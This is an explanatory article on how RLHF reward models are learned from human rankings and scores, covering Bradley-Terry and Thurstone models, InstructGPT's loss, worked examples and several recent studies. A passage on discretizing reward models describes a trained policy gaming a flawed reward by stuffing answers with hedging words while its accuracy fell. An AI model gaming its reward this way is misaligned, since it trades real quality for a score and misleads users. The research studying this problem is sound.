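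In the simplest version, every sample varies equally and independently:

*distance = √2 × z*

The distance between two samples is √2 × *z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the winning proportion on a bell curve. If people prefer one sample 76% of the time, *z* is 0.71 and the distance is 1. If they prefer it 92% of the time, the distance is 2. Distance is measured in standard deviations of a single sample's variation, and the √2 appears because both samples vary.

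Thurstone's full equation also covers variation that affects both samples together. For example, someone in a generous mood may see more merit in both. This shared variation cancels in the comparison, just as an annotator's severity does. Thurstone chose the zero of the scale arbitrarily and allowed no ties. He thought it safe to pool many people's choices unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features, as annotators are when they disagree about whether a short answer is a good one.

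### The Bradley-Terry formula

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model that is easier to calculate with. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable uses of such methods. In the model, each item has a positive strength:

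*P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)*

An item with a strength of 3 beats an item with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The odds also multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 6 to 1 that A beats C. Hamilton and colleagues show that the formula can be derived from this rule alone.

Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, which can be negative. Writing *r* for this logarithm gives:

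*P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

| Difference in reward | Chance that the higher response wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

In practice, Hamilton and colleagues note, the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models usually fit data almost equally well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that both models assume every response has one true value, each annotator sees that value with some personal bias, and she picks the response that looks better to her. Thurstone's model follows if the difference between her two biases has a normal distribution. Bradley-Terry follows if it has a logistic distribution, which is similar in shape but has slightly heavier tails. According to Sun and colleagues, neither the InstructGPT paper nor its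 predecessors spelled these assumptions out. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model of reward, again under specific assumptions.

### InstructGPT's loss

OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT policies of all three sizes. A version with 175 billion parameters could sometimes predict choices better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing power.

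The network starts with no useful rewards, so training has to find them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Taking the logarithm of each probability and reversing its sign gives a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

*loss for one pair = −log(sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other)))*

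When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It approaches zero as the preferred response's reward rises above the other's. If the preferred response's reward is far lower, the loss is roughly equal to the gap, so a gap of 5 points gives a loss of about 5.

Ouyang and colleagues average this loss over all the pairs in a ranking. A ranking of nine responses contains six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that without averaging, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss.

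### A worked example

In the sliced-apple example, the annotator ranked the full answer (A) first, then "Lemon juice." (B), the explanation of why apples turn brown (C) and the bad advice (D). Suppose a partly trained reward model gives them scores of 1.5, 0.5, 0.8 and −1.0. It scores C above B, though the annotator preferred B, perhaps because C is longer and reads more like a typical answer.

| Annotator's choice | Difference in reward | Probability of that choice under the model | Loss |
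|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.313 |
| A over C | 0.7 | 67% | 0.403 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 92% | 0.079 |
| B over C | −0.3 | 43% | 0.854 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 |
| C over D | 1.8 | 86% | 0.153 |
| Average | | | 0.334 |

The misordered pair accounts for 43% of the total loss. Swapping the rewards of B and C would lower the average loss to 0.284. Some loss would remain because the formula would give only modest probabilities to some of the choices.

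The gradient shows how the loss changes when each reward changes, and training moves the rewards in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, the push on each reward is the number of pairs the response won, minus the number the model predicted it would win, divided by the total number of pairs in the ranking.

| Response | Reward | Pairs won | Expected wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
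| A | 1.5 | 3 | 2.32 | +0.68 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.51 | +0.49 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 1.76 | −0.76 |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

A and B move up, and C and D move down. C gets the strongest push because the model predicted nearly two wins for it and it won only one pair. A still rises, although it is already in first place, because the model gave it less than a 100% chance of winning every pair. If training could change the four rewards directly, adding a sixth of each difference would bring them to 1.61, 0.58, 0.67 and −1.07, and a second such step would put B ahead of C.

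Each training update changes the network's parameters, so it alters the rewards of many responses besides the ones being compared. This lets the network score a response that no annotator has seen. It may learn, for instance, to score a very short answer to a practical question above a fluent paragraph that doesn't answer it.

A single ranking sets no limit on how far apart training can push the rewards. The top-ranked response, A, wins all its pairs, so the loss keeps falling however high A's reward rises. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite estimates: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one from the other group. A ranking without ties never meets this condition, because the top item never loses.

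Disagreement elsewhere in the data keeps the reward gaps finite. Suppose that across many similar prompts, annotators prefer the short practical answer to the fluent explanation 73% of the time. A network that scores these cases alike will learn a gap of about 1. The gap reflects how predictable the annotators' choice is, not necessarily how much better the preferred response is.

### Why the reward is not an Elo rating

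The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, uses nearly the same formula as the reward model. A lead of 400 Elo points gives odds of 10 to 1, so a reward difference of 1 is equivalent to about 174 points. Christiano and colleagues drew the comparison with chess in 2017, but only as an analogy. A common account of RLHF takes the analogy literally, saying that responses compete in head-to-head matches and receive Elo ratings, which then serve as rewards.

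Chess players earn ratings by playing many games. Public leaderboards can rate language models the same way, because each model produces many responses. Sun and colleagues describe a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. These ratings apply to whole models, but reinforcement learning needs a number for the response the policy has just written, which has never been in a comparison.

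Reward models are also trained on far too few comparisons to rate each response separately. If annotators see two responses per prompt, *N* responses yield only *N*/2 comparisons, but even the best possible method needs a number of random comparisons that grows in proportion to *N* log *N*. InstructGPT's longer rankings gave more pairs, but none between responses to different prompts. The network can still score each response because it predicts rewards from features of the text, much as a sports analyst might estimate a new team's strength from its players.

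Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss converges on the true reward, apart from an unknown constant, if there are enough comparisons and the true reward changes smoothly with the text's features. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly.

### Keeping each ranking in one batch

When Ouyang and colleagues split all the rankings into pairs and shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single training pass. It learned peculiarities of the training data that didn't carry over to new examples.

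A response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so a shuffled dataset can produce eight separate updates from the same text. After a few of them, a network with billions of parameters can memorise that the response usually wins without learning what makes it good. OpenAI had already found that the reward model overfit quickly when trained on the data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect within one pass.

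OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each response once, computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and averages the losses into a single update, so each response influences only one update.

A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, so one pass through the 33,207 training prompts took about 520 updates. Keeping each prompt's pairs together also saved computing time, because the model read each of nine responses once instead of eight times. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on unseen comparisons, but they give no figures for the shuffled version. They also found that changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, while extra passes through the data clearly made the model worse.

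### Ties and careless choices

The basic formula has no outcome for a tie. The half-votes that Christiano and colleagues gave to tied clips change the loss to:

*loss for a tie = −½ log(P(A beats B)) − ½ log(P(B beats A))*

This loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. If the annotator in the worked example had tied B and C, the half-votes would have pushed C's reward down and B's up until they were equal.

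InstructGPT's loss leaves out tied pairs, but the remaining pairs still provide some indirect evidence about the tied responses. If B and C tied, both would have lost to A and beaten D, and two responses with identical records tend towards the same reward. In the worked example, the five remaining pairs would lower both rewards but lower C's more, which would narrow the gap between them. Dropping ties therefore matters less in a ranking with several other responses than in a dataset of separate pairs, where a tied pair would disappear.

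Careless choices cause a different problem. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of choosing the worse response falls almost to zero as the gap in quality grows, and at a gap of 10 it is about 1 in 22,000. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the right choice is obvious. One such mistake at that gap gives a loss of 10, about as much as thirty average pairs in the worked example.

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time allows for such mistakes. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so the formula becomes:

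*P(A chosen) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05*

The model now gives every choice a probability of at least 5%, so the loss for one pair cannot exceed 3.0. At a gap of 10, the mistaken choice has almost no effect on the rewards, because the allowance for carelessness accounts for it. Close pairs are barely affected, and the loss for B over C in the worked example would fall only from 0.854 to 0.837. The loss that OpenAI published for InstructGPT has no such allowance, so an obvious mistake in a ranking has nearly the largest effect on the rewards that a single pair can have.

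### Modelling the whole order

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to the whole order instead of splitting a ranking into pairs. Under the model, the annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of all the responses still in the set.

With the rewards from the worked example, the chance of picking A first is 51%, the chance of then picking B from the remaining three is 39%, and the chance of picking C over D is 86%. Multiplying these gives a probability of 17% for the annotator's order, A, B, C, D. The order that matches the model's rewards, with C ahead of B, has a probability of 22%. Multiplying the probabilities of the six separate pairs would give only 13% for the annotator's order, which is too low because some of the probability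 goes to circular results that no ranking can contain. With only two responses, Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry are the same.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses both splitting a ranking into pairs and modelling its whole order. It assumes that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, so OpenAI's use of pairs was sound. But with large amounts of data, modelling the whole order gives more precise estimates from the same rankings.

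The difference is probably small. In the simplest case, where the responses are equally good and each has its own reward, the model's formulas imply that splitting rankings into pairs requires about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, for the same precision. The advantage also depends on the model's assumption that the odds of people ranking one response above another stay the same whatever else is in the list, but translation researchers have found that neighbouring texts can shift people's judgements. Lambert notes that the early Starling chat models used a loss of this kind, but the pairwise loss remains standard.

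### Where the zero lies

Adding 10 to all four rewards in the worked example would leave the loss unchanged, so the rankings don't determine which reward should count as zero. After training the reward model, OpenAI used it to score the demonstration responses that annotators had written, then shifted all rewards so that these responses averaged zero. A positive reward then means that a response scored above the average demonstration.

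This comparison is rough because annotators never ranked responses to different prompts against each other. Adding 3 to the reward of every response to just one prompt would also leave the training loss unchanged. Shifting all rewards by the same amount can't correct such differences between prompts. But the differences don't change which response is best, because the policy chooses only the response, not the prompt.

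The zero point of the reward can matter more in games and robotics, where rewards add up over time and a constant positive reward at every step makes a long episode more valuable than a short one. Comparisons of equally long clips could not determine where the zero point should be, so Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. They also fixed the standard deviation.

### From reward to reinforcement learning

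OpenAI's penalty for moving away from the starting model enters the reward like this:

*adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)*

Both probabilities refer to the exact response the policy wrote. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If response A has 60 tokens and the policy has become 10% more likely to produce each of them, the whole response is about 300 times as likely as before. The penalty is then 0.11, which lowers the reward from 1.5 to 1.39. If the policy has instead learned to write 60 tokens of gibberish, each of which had a 1 in 10,000 chance under the starting model and is now nearly certain, the penalty is about 11, which is larger than any reward in the example.

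Zhu and colleagues show why some caution like this is necessary. They construct a case with four possible actions in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the researcher collects. Using a cautious estimate for actions that rarely appear in the data avoids the problem. Zhu and colleagues consider OpenAI's penalty a practical way to apply the same principle.

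The penalty also makes the size of reward differences important. For a single prompt, the policy with the highest average adjusted reward gives each response a probability proportional to:

*probability under the starting model × e^(reward / β)*

With β at 0.02, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the theoretical best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150 compared with the starting model. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect as halving β. A limited training run may not reach this policy, but it moves toward it. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI also mixed in ordinary next-token training, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the models' results on some standard language tests.

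### How often the reward models were right

To check whether the reward models had learned more than the tastes of particular annotators, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the preferred response 72.4% (± 0.4) of the time for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% (± 0.9) for those left out.

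The drop of 2.8 points suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the annotators shared. The figures are also close to the highest accuracy possible given how often people disagree, because even a reward model that always predicted the more common view would be right only 73% to 84% of the time. But all the annotators had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

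Accuracy measures only whether the reward model gives the preferred response the higher reward. A model that gives the preferred response 1.5 and the other 1.4 has the same accuracy on that pair as one that gives them 1.5 and −3, although the two models would train a policy very differently.

### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the differences between rewards right. If it ranks all responses correctly, the best response will still have the highest reward. They call this property order consistency. Replacing the rewards 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and −1.0 with 100, 3, 2 and 1 would change every predicted probability, but the same response would have the highest reward.

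The argument is convincing when a system writes several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It is weaker for InstructGPT, because OpenAI trained the policy to balance reward against the penalty, and that balance depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

If only the order matters, simpler methods than Bradley-Terry are possible. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each response separately as a winner or a loser and training an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning. The classifier takes one response at a time, so researchers can use standard software. But its labels are cruder because they depend on which other response was in the comparison. In the apple example, B loses to A but beats C, so the same text would be labelled once as a loser and once as a winner.

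Sun and colleagues also prove that a model will, with high probability, agree with the true order if it agrees closely enough with annotators' choices. Their stated version requires more than 85% agreement. InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72%, and its annotators agreed with one another no more often than that, so the guarantee does not cover these models.

Sun and colleagues tested classifiers and Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs. The runs covered six language models, two datasets, three ways of generating responses, six levels of labelling error and four amounts of data, with five repetitions of each combination. They conclude that classifiers are an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry models. Because they controlled the amount of labelling error, the comparison is cleaner than one with real annotators, but real annotators' mistakes may follow patterns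 that the experiment did not include.

The same work questions whether annotators should compare only responses to the same prompt. Under one simple model of annotators' errors, doubling the spread of quality among responses raises the share of correct choices from 67% to 78%. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so comparing them should produce fewer mistakes, and it would also put responses to different prompts on a single scale. The calculation assumes that people can compare advice about apples with a condolence note as reliably as two pieces of advice about apples. That is a large assumption for InstructGPT, whose annotators had to work out what each customer wanted before they could judge any response.

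## What a reward learned from rankings cannot recover

Even a reward model that predicted every annotator's choices perfectly would lack information that the annotators had. They may have seen that every response to a prompt was bad, or that one mistake was trivial and another dangerous, but they could not record this in a ranking.

### Good sets and bad sets

Suppose a model writes four responses to a question about boiling eggs and four to a question about the safe dose of a painkiller. The egg answers are all correct and differ only in clarity. The painkiller answers all recommend too much, some by more than others. An annotator ranks each set, and the same rewards of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 fit both rankings equally well. No pair in the data contains an egg answer and a painkiller answer, so the loss doesn't penalize a reward model for scoring the least harmful painkiller answer above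 the least clear egg answer.

A reward learned from rankings can't recover a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. This is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* includes a proof that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt never changes which of two language models has the higher average reward.

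The level matters when someone compares rewards across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large pool of responses as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this use with small reward models trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned the differences between ratings within each prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. Each then picked the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the version that also learned the averages picked responses rated 0.118 points higher. The version trained only on differences ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt would have scored the worse selector higher.

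Reward models trained on comparisons learn some information about level, even though the loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This keeps every ranking within a prompt but removes much of the information about level. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on comparisons, and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. Models trained on comparisons probably learn about level because one network scores every prompt. If responses that ignore the question lose comparisons on many prompts, the network will give such a response a low reward even when all its rivals ignore the question too.

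This information is a by-product, so a developer who needs a dependable threshold has to ask annotators for it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject all the responses, which gives the reward a meaningful zero.

### Easy choices and important ones

If 90% of annotators prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 2.2. If 99% do, the gap is 4.6, and if everyone does, no finite gap is large enough.

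The gap therefore depends on how consistently people choose A, which may have little to do with how much better A is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives the example of two responses that are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly everyone will choose the clean one, just as nearly everyone will choose accurate health information over dangerous advice, so the formula assigns similar gaps to both pairs. Annotators without medical training might also split evenly between two treatment plans, which gives a gap of zero even though one plan would do great harm.

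By Thurstone's reasoning, the share of comparisons a response wins against another does measure the distance between them if people's impressions of every response vary by the same amount. That assumption is plausible for handwriting samples but much less plausible when one pair of responses differs in spelling and another in medical accuracy, because some differences are easier to see than others.

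### The case for asking about strength

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, argues that no number of comparisons can reliably identify the best model. The paper considers a developer choosing between whole language models and assumes that the developer's preferences are consistent: the developer can compare any two models, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has preferences over mixtures of models that meet two technical conditions. These assumptions imply that some reward exists for which the developer always prefers the model with the higher average reward.

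The next premise is that no available model is best on every prompt, so a change that improves some responses makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum checked this by tracking the loss on 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

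Suppose only two models are available, one better on a medical prompt and the other on a prompt about style. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about style. They would give identical answers to every comparison, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

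The proof is sound, but it shows only that no algorithm can be right for every possible developer, not how often the algorithms in use go wrong. It also treats each comparison as a fixed, error-free answer, whereas Bradley-Terry estimates the strength of a preference from how often people's answers vary. Whitfill and Slocum reply with the spelling example and add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair. The second reply is weaker because a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, whereas more data would not solve the problem in the spelling example.

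### What people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 hypothetical amounts that five annotators said they would pay for the better of two responses. The annotators reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. One of the higher amounts, 6.34, was for a full answer to a question about data structures over a spreadsheet error message. A more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a chattier one.

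In the most direct test, annotators judged pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which whole model she preferred. Training on the amounts favoured a model she liked at least as well as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods chose differently in only 48 cases, so an order was usually enough even here. In those 48, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 91.7% of the time and the comparisons 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the annotator had no preference.)

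Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on each kind of data, then checked how often it favoured the response that annotators preferred in held-out pairs.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| All, weighted by importance as judged by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
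| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on amounts did better on important differences and worse on style, which fits the argument. But these results are weaker evidence than the test with three prompts. Most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they have no margins of error. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the first row became 50% against 65%, and with a stronger one both methods scored 34%.

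### Whether one person's strength equals another's

A wealthy annotator may offer ten dollars for an improvement that matters less to her than a two-dollar improvement does to someone else. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's dollar amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by one constant changes nothing, but the theorem doesn't cover using a different constant for each annotator. Separate constants are reasonable if the annotators share the same preferences, saw similar pairs and differ only in how they express value in money. If one annotator really cares less about most differences, the division makes her preferences count as much as everyone else's.

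They also answer that they are not combining different people's preferences at all. The goal is to satisfy the developer, and annotators help measure what the developer wants. This avoids the problem of comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but only if annotators judge by the developer's standards. On a small set of shared examples, the five annotators agreed about 67% of the time, so they were not consistently applying one standard.

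A comparison avoids the question of scale by giving every choice the same weight. That can be an advantage, because an annotator can't gain influence by exaggerating, but it also means that someone with a great deal at stake counts no more than someone who barely cares.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose 80% of judgements favour response A over response B. The reward model learns a reward gap of about 1.4, but different groups of annotators could have produced that 80% split. In the table, a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 10.

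| Annotators | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, changes her answer | Average benefit of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% slightly prefer A, 20% strongly prefer B | 32% | 0% | −1.2 |
| 80% slightly prefer A, 20% slightly prefer B | 32% | 0% | +0.6 |
| 60% slightly prefer A, 40% are indifferent and choose at random | 32% | 20% | +0.6 |
| All slightly prefer A but choose wrongly a fifth of the time | 32% | 32% | +1.0 |

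If strengths of preference can be compared between people, B is the better response for the first group and A for the others. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance between A and B. Asking the same annotator twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and letting annotators decline to choose shows how many are indifferent. InstructGPT's annotators could mark ties, so OpenAI had some of this information before it removed the tied pairs.

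Neither remedy separates the first two groups in the table, because people with strong preferences and people with slight ones both give the same answer every time. More data of the same kind would not help either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method in a broad class that includes standard reward-model training can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary across annotators.

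### What the reward model learns instead

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority need the information to work out how to pay for college. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it would do more good on average.

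They prove that a reward model in this situation orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against all the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of responses is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any reward.

This rule can depart from the majority view as well as the average benefit. Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and 40% like brevity, and they compare three answers to the same question.

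| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Short | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| One word | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The long answer has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The reward model still scores the short answer highest, because everyone prefers it to the one-word answer. Without the one-word answer in the data, the long answer would score highest. So the order of two good responses can depend on which bad ones annotators happened to see.

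Hidden context does not always cause such errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators' valuations vary independently and in the same way for every response, the learned order matches the order of average value. Ordinary random error often varies this way. The errors arise when people differ much more about some responses than about others, as they do about the Pell Grant.

A model trained to predict numerical scores by minimising squared error would learn the average value people place on a response, provided everyone scored on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a few people with extreme preferences could dominate that average. Comparisons limit their influence, though annotators who know how their answers are combined can still gain by misreporting their preferences.

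*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a worst-case bound for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. If people choose against even their strongest preferences 1% of the time, the best achievable average benefit is at most about 2.34 times what this method delivers. The corresponding figure for ordinary RLHF remains an open question.

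### Showing where annotators differ

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each response, wider where annotators seem to disagree. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without including those labels in the model's input. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, a drop that revealed the mix of standards.

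Siththaranjan and colleagues also gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. One of the new models did so 32.1% of the time when responses were compared by their average reward, but 13.4% when they were compared by the bottom of their reward range, which penalises responses that divide annotators. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. They did not train a chatbot with these reward models. The width of the range depends on assumptions about how preferences vary, because comparisons alone don't determine it.

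### Differences between equally good responses

A reward model can also give equally correct answers different scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Any champion from that year is correct. One leading model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, so a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one.

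Even a reward model that always puts better responses above worse ones will rarely give two equally good responses the same number. Training on rankings without ties encourages the model to score them differently, because every pair in the data has a winner. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is how often the better of two responses gets the higher reward, and specificity is how often two equally good responses get nearly equal rewards. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, four well-known reward models scored between 93% and 99% for discriminative ability and between 35% and 45% for specificity.

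Reinforcement learning can exploit these spurious differences. Once a policy answers correctly, it can raise its reward only by changing other things the reward model responds to. Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model from data in which 80% of pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". The policy first learned to follow instructions, then filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate.

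To fix this, they group responses whose rewards are probably equal. They score each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, to measure how much the reward varies. Responses whose rewards are close, given that variation, go into one cluster and receive the same whole number. The numbers rise by one from each cluster to the next, starting with the worst. In the hedging experiment, this kept the policy's accuracy from falling.

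The grouping also merges some responses that differ in quality. For the reward model that changed most, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. In training runs with four existing reward models, the clusters gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons and no significant difference in the other 14. The evidence for no difference is weak, because each setting had only three runs. One of those 14 results was a drop from 51.6% to 33.4% on mathematics problems, caused by a single failed run. All the experiments used the same language model.

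Clustering discards the sizes of the gaps, whereas Whitfill and Slocum want to measure them better. Both proposals respond to the concern that a gap inferred from comparisons is a poor guide to how much better one response is than another.

### When an order is enough

Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires knowing only their order. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, training on correct average ratings instead of shuffled ones raised the quality of responses selected across prompts by 0.078 points. When choosing the best of four responses to one prompt, the gain was 0.021, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

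Using information about how strongly annotators prefer one item to another can make the right order harder to find. In simulations in *When Less Is More* (2025), a simple counting method needed fewer comparisons to recover the true order when it ignored how strongly each item had won. Annotators' reports of strength also contain errors, which can outweigh the benefit of the extra detail.

The KL penalty in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning made the sizes of the reward gaps between responses matter. They would matter even without the penalty, because the same parameters produce every response, so improving the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another.

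Better information about the strength of preferences helps only if the rest of training preserves it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces annotators' judgements to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Some reinforcement learning algorithms discard more information about strength. The original version of GRPO, the algorithm that Viswanathan and colleagues used, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. A set of responses that differ only in spelling can then change the policy as much as a set that differ in whether their medical advice is safe.

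## Reward models trained on scores, and formats that mix the two

OpenAI probably had enough 1-to-7 scores to train InstructGPT's reward model on them instead of rankings. This method is simpler than Bradley-Terry. Kreutzer et al. had used it for translation in 2018, and other researchers have since tried it on chatbots. Some of them also had comparisons of the same responses to test it against.

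### Fitting a reward model to scores

A reward model trained on scores has the same structure as one trained on rankings. Only the loss is different:

*loss for one response = (predicted score − annotator's score)²*

Fitting a model to numbers in this way is called regression. The annotator in the sliced-apple example scored the four responses 6, 5, 2 and 1. Suppose a partly trained model predicts 5, 3, 4 and 2. The squared errors are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the average loss is 2.5. Training pushes each prediction towards the annotator's score for that response. The prediction for B rises because it is 2 points too low, whatever the model predicts for C.

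If every prediction were 1 point higher, the order and the gaps would stay the same, and so would a Bradley-Terry loss, but the average squared error would rise to 3.5. A regression model can therefore learn how good a response is on the annotators' scale, which rankings don't record.

It also absorbs the annotators' severity, and with little data it may fit one person's severity as if it were quality. A developer can avoid this by fitting the difference between two scores from the same person, where severity cancels:

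*loss for one pair = (predicted difference − difference in scores)²*

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists several methods that use squared losses of this kind.

A developer can also collect scores and train only on their order, because the loss doesn't have to match the question annotators were asked. *Pointwise or Pairwise* gives an example from mathematical reasoning, in which Guan and colleagues turned numerical values into pairs and trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. This was more accurate than training by regression on the values themselves. The values came from a search algorithm, so the improvement didn't come from reducing the effects of annotators' severity or inconsistency. A pairwise loss can evidently help for other reasons, as it did in the 2017 robotics experiment, where the scores contained no errors.

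### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same text. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of these responses, one group of 13 crowd workers scored the responses separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the responses in each pair, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged 42,000 pairs in both formats.

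The researchers then converted the scores into choices by checking which response in each pair had the higher score.

| Scores and comparisons of a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Gave a tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and rankings were inconsistent on about 60% of pairs, but most of that inconsistency comes from ties. The two formats gave opposite winners on only one pair in seven when people judged and one in eleven when the model did.

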